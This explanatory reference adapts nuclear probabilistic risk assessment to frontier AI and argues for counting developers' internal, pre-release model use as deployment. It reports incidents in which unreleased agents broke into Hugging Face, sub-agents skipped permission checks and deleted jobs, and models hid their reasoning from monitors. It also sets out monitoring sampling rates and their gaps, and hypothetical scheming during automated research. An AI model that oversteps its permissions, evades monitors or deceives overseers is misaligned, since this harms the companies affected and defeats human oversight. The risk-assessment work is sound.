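# Counting internal and pre-release use of frontier AI models as deployment

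## What is being counted, and why deployment needs a definition

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The companies that build these models tend to use them internally for weeks or months before selling them, and some models never go on sale. Staff and automated systems inside the company use the new model for research, writing code and building its successor while customers still have the older one.

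Risk assessors care about this early use because they want to estimate how often a developer deploys a misaligned model, meaning one disposed to act against what its developer intends. A model can have this disposition before it has done any harm, and an ordinary error does not make it misaligned. Counting only from release day leaves out everything such a model did inside the company, while counting all the times it ran gives a larger number that no longer measures the same thing.

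The interest in counting comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into chains of events and estimates how often each chain occurs. Engineers developed the method for nuclear power and aerospace, and its use in nuclear power shows what kind of event is worth counting.

### From a broken pipe to a damaged core

Early nuclear power regulators posited certain bad accidents and used pessimistic assumptions to calculate an upper bound on the harm to the public, without estimating how likely the accidents were. This changed in 1975 with the Reactor Safety Study of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first large-scale use of event-tree and fault-tree diagrams.

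An analyst begins with an initiating event that disturbs the normal running of the plant, such as a broken pipe, the example in an NRC fact sheet. The reactor then has to shut down, emergency pumps have to deliver water, and operators have to respond correctly. The analyst draws each of these safety barriers as a fork in an event tree, with success on one branch and failure on the other. To estimate the chance of failure at a fork, the analyst draws a fault tree, which traces the failure ("no emergency cooling") back to the combinations of stuck valves, dead batteries and human errors that could cause it. Some paths through the event tree end in a safe recovery, and others end with damage to the reactor core. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage.

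If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and emergency cooling fails in one of every 100 breaks (both numbers are invented), that path contributes one damaged core per 100,000 years. A real assessment adds up many such paths.

NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* divides the analysis into three levels, and all this is only Level 1. Level 2 starts from a damaged core and estimates whether the containment, the structure around the reactor, will hold and how much radioactivity will escape if it doesn't. Level 3 estimates the illness, deaths and contaminated land that the escaped radioactivity would cause. NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* describes each level's results as a conditional input to the next. Only Level 3 estimates harm to the public, and its results depend on the wind, the rain, the number of people living nearby and the success of the evacuation.

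### Why engineers count damaged cores instead of deaths

Since 1986, the NRC's official goal has been to keep the risk of prompt death near a nuclear plant below 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents, with the same ratio for cancer deaths. Nobody can check this by counting deaths because, as What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* points out, reactor accidents are too rare to produce the kind of statistics that daily car crashes do. Calculating the death toll instead adds uncertainty about weather and evacuation to the uncertainty about the plant.

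So the regulators moved to an event nearer the plant, damage to the reactor core. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 NRC history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, reports that in 1990 the commissioners called a core damage probability of less than 1 in 10,000 per year of operation "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". For one class of new designs, they also accepted a companion target that containment should fail in no more than one in ten core damage accidents. Multiplying the two targets gives one containment failure per 100,000 years of operation, the same figure that EPRI, the power industry's research institute, reports as the subsidiary goal for large early releases of radioactivity. By 1993 the NRC's advisory committee considered the pair an adequate stand-in for the health goals.

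Core damage is thus a surrogate end state, an intermediate event that is easier to estimate than the final catastrophe and marks where the first part of an assessment stops. It has critics as a statistic, but it can stand in for deaths for three fairly plain reasons. Nearly every reactor accident that could kill people outside the site damages the core first. Engineers can tell a damaged core from a sound one. And once the core is damaged, the chance of a serious release does not vary widely between accidents, so a plant that halves its core damage frequency roughly halves its danger to the public.

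Even here the fit is imperfect. The NRC's current Level 3 project includes spent fuel storage, which earlier studies left out, and an accident in a storage pool need not involve the core. The chance of a release after core damage also depends on the type of reactor. In 1990 the commissioners accepted that the subsidiary targets might differ between design classes, because some designs have no conventional containment. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) treats the existing surrogates as specific to light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, and considers a broader metric for rules that have to cover every technology.

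The same history contains a failed surrogate, which is the more useful precedent for AI. In 1986 the NRC proposed that a "large release" of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, before defining exactly what counted as one. In 1989 the staff suggested defining it as any release that could cause an early death off the site, and in 1990 they suggested defining it by a quantity of radioactivity, to be specified later. By 1993 they had concluded that any definition, at that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to represent, and the commissioners let them stop trying to define the term.

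### The same split for an AI developer

Carried over to AI, with the deployment of a misaligned model in the place of core damage, the calculation has two factors:

catastrophe frequency = frequency of misaligned deployment × conditional catastrophe probability

The first factor is a rate, such as events per developer per year. The second is the chance that a catastrophe follows, given that a misaligned model has been deployed in a specified way. Statutes can supply the definition of "catastrophe". According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern risks that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

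Others have divided the problem at much the same point. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) has separate premises for whether people will build misaligned, power-seeking systems that are attractive to deploy, and for whether such systems, once deployed, will disempower humanity. It puts the probability of the whole chain at about 5 per cent by 2070, with a range of roughly 1 to 40 per cent for low and high inputs. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, likewise separate the deployment of misaligned systems from the powers those systems later receive and from the difficulty of detecting and stopping them. They give no numbers for any of these because they think the numbers would be falsely precise. The general form is older than either work. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*,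 write risk as the frequency of a triggering event, times the probability that the rest of the sequence follows, times the harm. This is the two-factor formula with the size of the harm left open.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) made an early proposal, though perhaps not the first, to treat deployment itself as the event. They call an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of humans could then stop it. They call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive the result. Their "deployment event" happens when such a system is deployed, or when an already deployed system becomes one.

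This event is a poor surrogate for an assessor because it is defined as the point after which extinction can no longer be prevented. The conditional probability of catastrophe is therefore 1, and splitting the risk into two factors leaves all the difficulty in estimating the first. Nuclear engineers would have the same problem if they counted core damage only when it killed people nearby. An assessor needs a milder event that a developer could survive several times, and the working definition of misalignment above describes one.

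How well does the milder event meet the conditions that core damage meets?

It precedes most of the catastrophes in question, since these are by assumption the ones that start with a model acting against its developer's intentions. Some would still go around it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which splits existential risk at a different intermediate event, a civilization-scale catastrophe, adds a second term for outcomes that never pass through that event, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. The two-factor formula needs the same repair:

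catastrophe frequency = (frequency of misaligned deployment × conditional catastrophe probability) + frequency of catastrophes that bypass misaligned deployment

Misalignment is much harder to recognize than a problem in a reactor. Unlike nuclear fuel, a misaligned model might behave differently during an inspection, and no instrument measures its disposition directly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) identifies this adversarial element as the one thing AI safety has to add to the nuclear approach, which it otherwise adopts in full. A record with no misaligned deployments may therefore mean that there were none or that nobody noticed them, so an assessor has to estimate the probability of detection separately.

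Stability is the weakest point. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, lists the worlds that a single conditional probability has to cover. In some, well-behaved AI systems already help with defence. In others, earlier warning incidents have provoked a strong response, or a misaligned system appears suddenly and improves too fast for anyone to react. The chance of catastrophe differs greatly between these worlds, so any single figure is an average that shifts whenever the mix of cases does.

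The method also faces broader objections. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that analysts cannot break a neural network into components with known failure rates, as they can a power grid, and that an AI system may find ways to fail that no event tree includes. They propose estimating in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. These objections apply most to the second factor, because the assessor must imagine what a misaligned model would do and how people would respond. The first factor concerns events inside identifiable companies, which is a good reason to start with it, but assessors can estimate it only if "deployment" has a boundary.

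### From training run to release

A model goes through several stages before it reaches the public, starting with training. The developer fits the model to a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further on tasks, rewarding success. In many of these tasks the model already uses tools to run code, edit files or search the web. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model's weights (its learned numerical settings) at particular points.

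Testing overlaps with training. Staff and sometimes outside evaluators measure what a checkpoint can do and look for dangerous behaviour. They may use a helpful-only model, a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. A checkpoint that looks good enough then goes into internal use, meaning practical work, rather than training or testing, for the developer's staff or automated systems. Limited access for selected outside customers or testers often follows, and then general release. The stages need not come in this order, and a company may well use one checkpoint for its daily work while it trains and tests the next. Pre-release exposure covers all use of a model before general release in which its actions could affect people or systems.

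At which point has the developer deployed the model?

The harm that assessors worry about can occur before a model is released. A LessWrong post on Anthropic's misalignment risk model summarises a threat model published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In it, an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. This could happen within the developer's own organisation before release. If deployment means release, the obvious and ordinary sense of the word, a catastrophe that began this way would fall into the bypass term of the formula, which is small when the surrogate is good.

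Critch and Krueger saw part of the difficulty in 2020, when they asked what counts as deployment. Their list of scenarios includes involuntary deployment, so they did not think deployment always takes a decision by the developer. In a footnote, they also left open whether a system that builds a second system has brought about a disaster that the second one causes. That was a puzzle about definitions at the time, but it now applies to the ordinary work of a company that uses its unreleased model to build the next one.

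Changing what counts as deployment changes both how often misaligned models are deployed and the average chance that each deployment causes a catastrophe. Suppose a developer releases one misaligned model every 100 years, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and over the same period uses four more only internally, each with a 1 per cent chance. Counting only the release gives 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.001 catastrophes a year, and omits the 0.0004 from internal use. Counting all five gives 0.05 deployments a year with an average 2.8 per cent chance of catastrophe, or 0.0014 catastrophes a year. An assessor who raises the frequency to 0.05 but keeps the 10 per cent probability gets 0.005, more than three times the correct figure.

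## Finding out what developers run before release

The four internal-only models in the last example were hypothetical. To replace them with real ones, an assessor needs to know which versions a developer runs before release, who or what uses them, for which tasks, with which permissions and safeguards, and for how long. The developer holds most of this information, and everyone else has to piece it together from documents that mostly serve other purposes.

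Outsiders can learn about a publicly sold model from customer complaints and researchers' tests. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders have no such evidence about a model used only inside the company, so even regulators cannot independently find out which systems exist or what staff do with them. Some laws now require developers to report on internal use, though the reports are largely confidential.

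### Which models are running, and since when

The developer's regular publications are the place to start. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and, with each release, a system card, which is a long document on the model's abilities and risks. In October 2026, the company said in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that it was also trying to publish separate reports on its models' behaviour more often.

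Developers publish a system card only when they release a model, so a model that is never released may never get one. Outsiders learned about two such models, Model 1 and Model 2, from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Both are successors to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's top model with outside users at the time. Model 2 is the more capable, and researchers use it heavily to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic has no plan to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The risk report came out on 14 August but covered only the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), so a model that staff first used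 in late July would not be covered until the next report.

Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, is better documented. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, Anthropic says it deployed the model first to its own staff and then to a small set of customers, but did not make it generally available. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put the start of internal use at least six weeks before the public announcement. Counting back from 7 April gives a start date of about 24 February. Because six weeks is a minimum and internal use continued after the announcement, an assessor would enter the start as "on or before 24 February" and leave the end date open.

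Internal use can also begin in stages. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had delayed "full internal deployment" of a frontier model and limited its use while testing continued. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a model built for long tasks to a limited group of staff, paused their access when it failed in ways the company's tests had missed, and later restored it. If the inventory listed only one start date and one end date, the assessor would count the pause as time in use and treat a small pilot as company-wide use. The inventory needs separate dates for pilot, restricted and full use, plus the dates of any pause.

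Product names can also mislead, because two products may share the same weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 went on general release with broader blocking classifiers, the automatic filters that stop dangerous requests or answers. Mythos 5 remained open only to invited organisations. A list of weights would show one released model, while a list of products would show one released and one restricted. It is safer to record both the weights and the configuration, and decide later which to count.

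### What a model can do inside the company

Customers usually reach a model through an interface that logs requests and limits permissions. The developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests and may have added filters. Kwon and Casper explain that staff inside the company may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. The model may read the company's private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. It may also do work that no customer would give it, such as helping to design its successor, so a fault in internal work can carry over into later public products.

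Kwon and Casper describe what companies often do or could do, and the details differ between models. Anthropic gives some details for Mythos Preview. Staff used the model in research, model training, security and the safeguards on released products. It worked extensively as an autonomous agent, using tools to carry out tasks in many steps, and it could use computing resources. It was not allowed to manage access controls, which determine who can reach which systems. Anthropic still concluded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions in its risk assessment, and that limited permissions alone could not rule out any of the routes to harm.

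Helpful-only models need their own entries. Companies use them in research because refusals get in the way, and in tests because a refusal can hide what a model can do. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes a cyber test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable unreleased model, both without guardrails. A helpful-only model is not misaligned merely because it obeys a harmful request, since its developer made it to obey. But the lack of refusals makes it easier for an employee with bad intentions, or an intruder, to misuse the model.

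Recording who is using a model is harder when the user is a program. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview ran both with and without frequent human interaction, but doesn't give the split. At OpenAI, an engineer can queue a batch of software bugs and leave several agents to write and test the fixes on their own, according to Every, a business and technology publication. Agents can also start other agents. Anthropic's August report, as retold by ai.rud.is, describes an employee who gave an open-ended task to an agent on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks. The company did not log that employee's use, so an inventory compiled from the logs would have missed the sub-agents, and nobody knew about them until one deleted a large number of computing jobs.

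Although internal safeguards may be weaker in some respects, a developer can watch its own staff's agents more closely than a customer's and can shut down its own computers. The assessor should therefore list the safeguards in force for each configuration rather than infer them from the word "internal".

### How much work the models do

The most familiar measure is the share of Anthropic's code that AI writes. Transformer reports the company's June 2026 figure that Claude writes over 80 per cent of its internal code. Kwon and Casper, writing some months earlier, cite Amodei's estimate that AI generated about 90 per cent. In *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 quotes a passage from Anthropic's August risk report. In that passage, Anthropic gives no percentage but states that Claude has written the large majority of the code merged into its production codebase,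 and that AI assistance has clearly sped up its research and development, though by less than a factor of two.

These figures can all be true, but they may measure different things. If a model drafts 1,000 lines and an engineer keeps 200, a count of the code it generated will be five times the count of its code that was merged. A bigger problem for the inventory is that none of the figures separates unreleased models from those already on sale. Anthropic's share would look the same if its engineers wrote most of their code with a public version of Claude.

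OpenAI's figures on internal use measure different things. Transformer reports that over six months the company increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but it could now be nearly all of the company's computing power or still quite small. Every reports that the desktop app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached nearly 100 per cent adoption inside the company within weeks of the release of GPT-5.5. Staff have no limit on how much text the models process for them, and many get new models before the public does. But the adoption figure measures how many people use the app, so someone who opens it once may count the same as someone who runs twenty agents all night.

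All these numbers come from the companies. The Next Web noted that no independent third party had verified any of the usage figures in an OpenAI paper on its employees' use of Codex. The companies' numbers are good evidence that internal use is large, but poor evidence of how many hours any unreleased model ran. An assessor would have to guess at nearly every step to convert a share of code into running time.

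### What the developers monitor

On 18 November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI divided a model's life into three stages:

- **Research:** staff train, test and use models in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from other systems.
- **Internal deployment:** employees use models for practical work.
- **External deployment:** people and organisations more broadly get access.

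A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

Internal deployment in this scheme is close to what this reference calls internal use, though OpenAI mentions only employees, and much of the work now passes between automated systems. The research stage includes some "use" as well as training and testing, so a model may do useful work before internal deployment officially starts. The short definitions also have no obvious place for outside evaluators or early customers, who are neither employees nor the public "more broadly".

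OpenAI's safeguards change when a model moves from research to internal deployment. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation because it is less certain of the model's alignment. Once the model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, controls on the surrounding system and real-time monitoring.

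OpenAI's monitoring coverage has changed so fast that any entry needs a date. The Spanish-language Diario TI reported in *OpenAI* that in July 2026 the company had no misalignment monitors running in the internal cyber tests from which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) that by mid-August a new monitoring requirement applied to all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, its next flagship, OpenAI extended the requirement to every run that involved tools.

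The description OpenAI published on 29 October uses different thresholds. Diario TI lists every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, most workloads for models above GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal Codex traffic. Business Today, in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, shortens this to all "frontier" runs and evaluations plus internal Codex use, which sounds broader to readers who don't know OpenAI's thresholds. In November, OpenAI claimed to cover all internal deployments that use tools and "most" internal and external settings overall. This gives an assessor very little to enter for external deployment.

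In these statements, "monitored" means that software examines the activity and a person sees only a fraction of it. Lightweight classifiers first check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. They pass suspicious cases, plus a random 5 per cent of the rest, to a reviewing model that reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. An investigating agent can then go through the full history. For sensitive work, further software compares that history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.

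Anthropic's August report has more detail on sampling. The monitors work offline, after the event, and ai.rud.is lists these rates:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning from common agent software | Model's output only | All |
| Written reasoning in outputs that involve tools | Model's output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool actions by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
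| Other internal traffic that involves tools | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The monitor that reads both input and output eventually sees about half of the text that agents process. That is more than the 25 per cent rate, presumably because later inputs repeat much of what the agent did before. At the 0.2 per cent rate, the monitor reads one action in 500. If it picked each action independently, there would be a roughly 18 per cent chance that it read any of an agent's 100 actions, and it might still not recognise a problem. A second filter passes about 50 agent histories a week to researchers for manual review.

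Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all agent use and can be disabled in simple ways, which it describes only in the unredacted report. At the end of August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal agent use of frontier models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The rates in the table are therefore probably out of date, and an assessor should apply them only to the period that the August report covers.

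### Who outside the company gets early access

Evaluators are the best-documented group. Developers tend to give them a checkpoint shortly before release. The blogger miclchen collected the access times published by developers and evaluators in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days. The UK government's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments would have taken too long.

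Among recent models in the compilation, GPT-5 had the longest documented window for outside testing. METR received a first checkpoint four weeks before release and worked on it for three weeks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Anthropic's own staff had Mythos Preview for at least 30 working days before the announcement, ten times as long as the UK institute had with the previous model.

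An assessor should confirm each duration in the system card that the entry quotes, because the compiler produced the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked it. The original documents can also differ. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks. The list omits every model without a published duration. The checkpoint that evaluators tested may also differ from the one later released to the public or, more importantly here, from the one staff were using at the time.

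If staff start using a model before a safety test finishes, the test cannot have screened the model for internal use. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, surveyed AI companies on whether external safety tests happened before, after or only partly before "broad internal deployment", and what level of safety testing they require before such deployment. An assessor could send both questions to a developer unchanged. A promise to test "before deployment" often doesn't show whether testing will come before internal use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI planned in August 2026 to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra before the company deployed it, but it was already running Astra in its own research.

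Longer access is becoming more common. CyberScoop reports that by the end of November 2026, Anthropic had embedded METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will see selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Evaluators with this access could check parts of an inventory against the developer's records, which no outsider can do from a system card.

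Selected customers used early models for practical work. Mythos Preview went to a few of them through a research access programme, and Mythos 5 went to invited organisations through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure critical software. Use by contractors is easier to overlook. According to ai.rud.is, roughly 50,000 people at outside vendors gave feedback on Anthropic's models in about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. An assessor would need to know how many of these exchanges involved unreleased versions. In a separate case, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks, so access was not limited to people Anthropic had chosen.

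### A blank inventory

The table below covers one configuration of one model, and an assessor would fill in a new copy whenever the weights, permissions or safeguards change materially. The assessor should write "none" only after checking that there is nothing to report, and "unknown" if it was impossible to check. The last column shows how much of each field can be filled in from the public sources above.

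| Field | What to record | Entry | Public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, checkpoint, relation to any released model | | Some names; checkpoints mostly **empty** |
| Configuration | Standing instructions, refusal training, filters | | Scattered details |
| Start of internal use | Separate dates for pilot, restricted and full use | | Mostly **empty**; a latest possible date for Mythos Preview |
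| Pauses and end | Every interruption, and the date of withdrawal | | A few announced pauses |
| Checks before internal use | Tests and reviews, with dates and results | | Processes described; dates mostly **empty** |
| Human users | Teams, contractors, number of people | | Broad groups; numbers by model **empty** |
| Automated users | Agents and systems that call the model | | **Empty** |
| Tasks | Research, coding, training, security, data generation | | Broad categories |
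| Permissions | Internet, code, clusters, training runs, access controls | | Partial for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's internal deployments |
| Amount of running | Agent-hours or text processed, by month | | **Empty** by model |
| Unattended running | Share of agent work with no person watching | | **Empty** |
| Monitoring | Method, share of traffic read, dates in force | | Partial; Anthropic withholds some weaknesses |
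| Unlogged use | Users, tools or clusters outside the logs | | One described case; extent **empty** |
| Outside evaluators | Organisation, checkpoint, first and last day | | Durations for some models |
| Early customers | Number, tasks, permissions, dates | | Programmes named; most details **empty** |

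## Deciding whether internal use counts as deployment

After completing the inventory, an assessor still has to decide which entries count as deployments. Three rules cover the plausible answers, and each wider rule counts everything the narrower ones do. The names of the rules are original to this reference.

Under the release-only count, a developer deploys a model when customers or the public receive it. The internal-use count adds practical work that the developer's staff or automated systems do with a model. The full-exposure count also includes tests and training runs in which the model acts through tools, for instance by running code or searching the web.

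| Activity | Release-only | Internal-use | Full-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sells the model or gives it to selected customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff use it for research or to write code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agents work on the company's code overnight with nobody watching | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluators test it with tools | No | No | Yes |
| It uses tools during a training run | No | No | Yes |
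| Testers ask it questions and read the answers | No | No | No |
| Its weights sit in storage | No | No | No |

The choice of rule affects whether and when a model counts as deployed. Researchers use Anthropic's Model 2 heavily, but the company has no plan to release it, so it adds nothing to the release-only count, however long it runs. Mythos Preview enters the internal-use count on or before 24 February 2026, but it doesn't enter the release-only count until selected customers have it. The versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI tested without guardrails in July 2026 count only under the full-exposure rule, unless staff also used them for ordinary work.

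### Where others draw the line

Researchers who study in-house use generally call it a kind of deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". This definition follows the International AI Safety Report, which divides deployment into internal (for the developer's own use) and external (for the public or for private customers). Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words and add that a company still building a tool it can't yet operate is developing the tool rather than deploying it.

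These definitions come close to the internal-use count, but the word "exclusively", read strictly, excludes in-house use as soon as the first customer gets access. Staff continue to use the model in-house after that, and they may keep permissions that no customer has. Stix and colleagues' definition could still cover this use, because they count instructions and connected databases as part of an AI "system", so the in-house configuration could be a separate system. The internal-use count avoids the problem because it depends on what people do with the model, regardless of who else has it.

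A broader definition comes from an online forum discussion about what a developer should do after catching a model trying to escape. There, "deploy" means any use of the model, inside or outside the company. The only exception is careful safety experiments, evaluations and tests that are extremely likely to be safe even if the model is scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend). The exception makes sense here because researchers need to study a model that has just tried to escape.

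This definition falls between the internal-use and full-exposure counts, and it has a flaw that matters more to an assessor than to a safety team. Somebody has to judge whether each test was careful enough to leave out. If people judge this afterwards, they will tend to count the tests that went wrong, because those plainly weren't safe, and leave out similar tests that went well, so the resulting frequency would be too high. An assessor using the exception should classify every test before knowing how it ended.

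Not everyone who worries about internal use calls it deployment. METR uses "deployment" only for public release and discusses "internal usage" separately, but argues that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before internal usage becomes widespread. The law is also unsettled. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether European Union law covers internal deployment. An assessor can therefore choose a rule based on its usefulness, as long as they state that rule in the published estimate.

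### The case for counting internal use

Testing cars and drugs just before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the people who use them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that powerful AI is different because a company can endanger outsiders merely by possessing a model or using it in-house. Thieves may steal the weights, or employees may misuse the model in secret. An AI agent may pursue goals that nobody intended, and could sabotage research or copy its own weights to computers the company doesn't control. METR adds that some of this could happen during training.

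Only part of this list belongs in a count of misaligned deployments. Theft and misuse by employees can happen even when a model is well-behaved, so they need their own frequencies. In the two-factor formula, they fall under catastrophes that bypass misaligned deployment. The count should include cases where a misaligned model sabotages the company's work or acts without permission on its systems or other people's. Both kinds of harm can occur before release. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, unreleased models attacked an outside company.

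One of the two dangers that Stix and colleagues examine in detail is losing control of a model that automates AI research. In their scenario, a company gives that job to a model without knowing that it is scheming. The model gains computing power and access in the ordinary course of the work and helps design its successors, which in turn help design theirs. Because it conceals its aims, nobody notices until it is hard to stop. The scenario is hypothetical and concerns systems more capable than those that existed when the report came out in April 2025. The evidence they could cite then was modest. Models had schemed in controlled experiments, but incompetently. Still, the scenario shows how a model with a few hundred users inside an AI company could matter more than one with millions outside.

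The timing of internal use adds to the risk. Stix and colleagues expect companies to discover some of what a model can do, good and bad, by putting it to work. During that period the company understands the model least, and it may already have given the model wide permissions. They also give two reasons why safeguards might be weaker for internal use. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff have a reason to loosen them. Companies also have less commercial reason to make a tool reliable when only employees see it, because their reputation and customer satisfaction depend on it less. They said this was speculative because companies had published so little. Anthropic's later account of Mythos Preview supports the point about wide permissions but doesn't establish whether safeguards are weaker overall.

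OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues, who expected companies never to release some later systems. A company that can automate its own researchers may gain more from doing so than from selling access to the model, and withholding the model also keeps it from competitors. They cite Safe Superintelligence, a company that says it plans to make only one product, a safe superintelligence. Anything it builds before then would presumably stay internal.

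By late 2026, safety had become another reason to keep models in-house. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. People at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal deployment, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The article also reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used a research version of Claude that is not on sale to produce and present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The internal-use count would include this use because it is practical work.

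The article's anonymous sources mostly report fears, so it is weak evidence that any particular model is misaligned, but better evidence that keeping the most worrying models internal is a realistic option. If a company kept every dangerous model in-house, its frequency of misaligned deployment under the release-only count would fall to zero. The company would appear to have become safer, even though its staff and automated systems still used those models every day.

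Anthropic rejected that inference. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases, and did not address internal use. Business Today, summarising the same reporting, notes that researchers see risks in internal testing as well as use.

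### Objections

#### Counting internal use may punish companies for looking

Developers find faults by using their models. OpenAI's staff pilot of its model for long tasks, for example, exposed failures that testing had missed. If every such discovery adds to a company's total of misaligned deployments, the company can most easily keep that total low by not looking for faults.

The objection conflates how much a model ran with what people noticed while it ran, and an assessor should record these separately. Only what people noticed depends on their vigilance, and the assessor can correct for that with the detection probability, which is the chance that somebody recognises and records a misaligned deployment as one. In a hypothetical example, two companies each use ten misaligned models internally over the same long period. One monitors closely and recognises eight, while the other recognises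 two. The careful company looks four times worse in the raw record, but dividing by detection probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gives ten for both.

In practice, nobody knows the detection rate, given here as 0.2, and a company that barely looks has little basis for estimating it. The rate may also be falling for the newest models. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them. The correction is therefore sound in theory but too unreliable for ranking companies by their totals. A regulator or insurer that rewarded low raw counts would create the incentive the objectors fear.

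A fault found internally should still count. If a misaligned model had access to a company's code for a month before anyone noticed the misalignment, the company used a misaligned model for a month. Finding the fault early makes a catastrophe less likely, which is a reason to lower the probability that a misaligned deployment leads to catastrophe, but not the frequency of misaligned deployments.

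#### Fewer people use the model, and the company can withdraw it quickly

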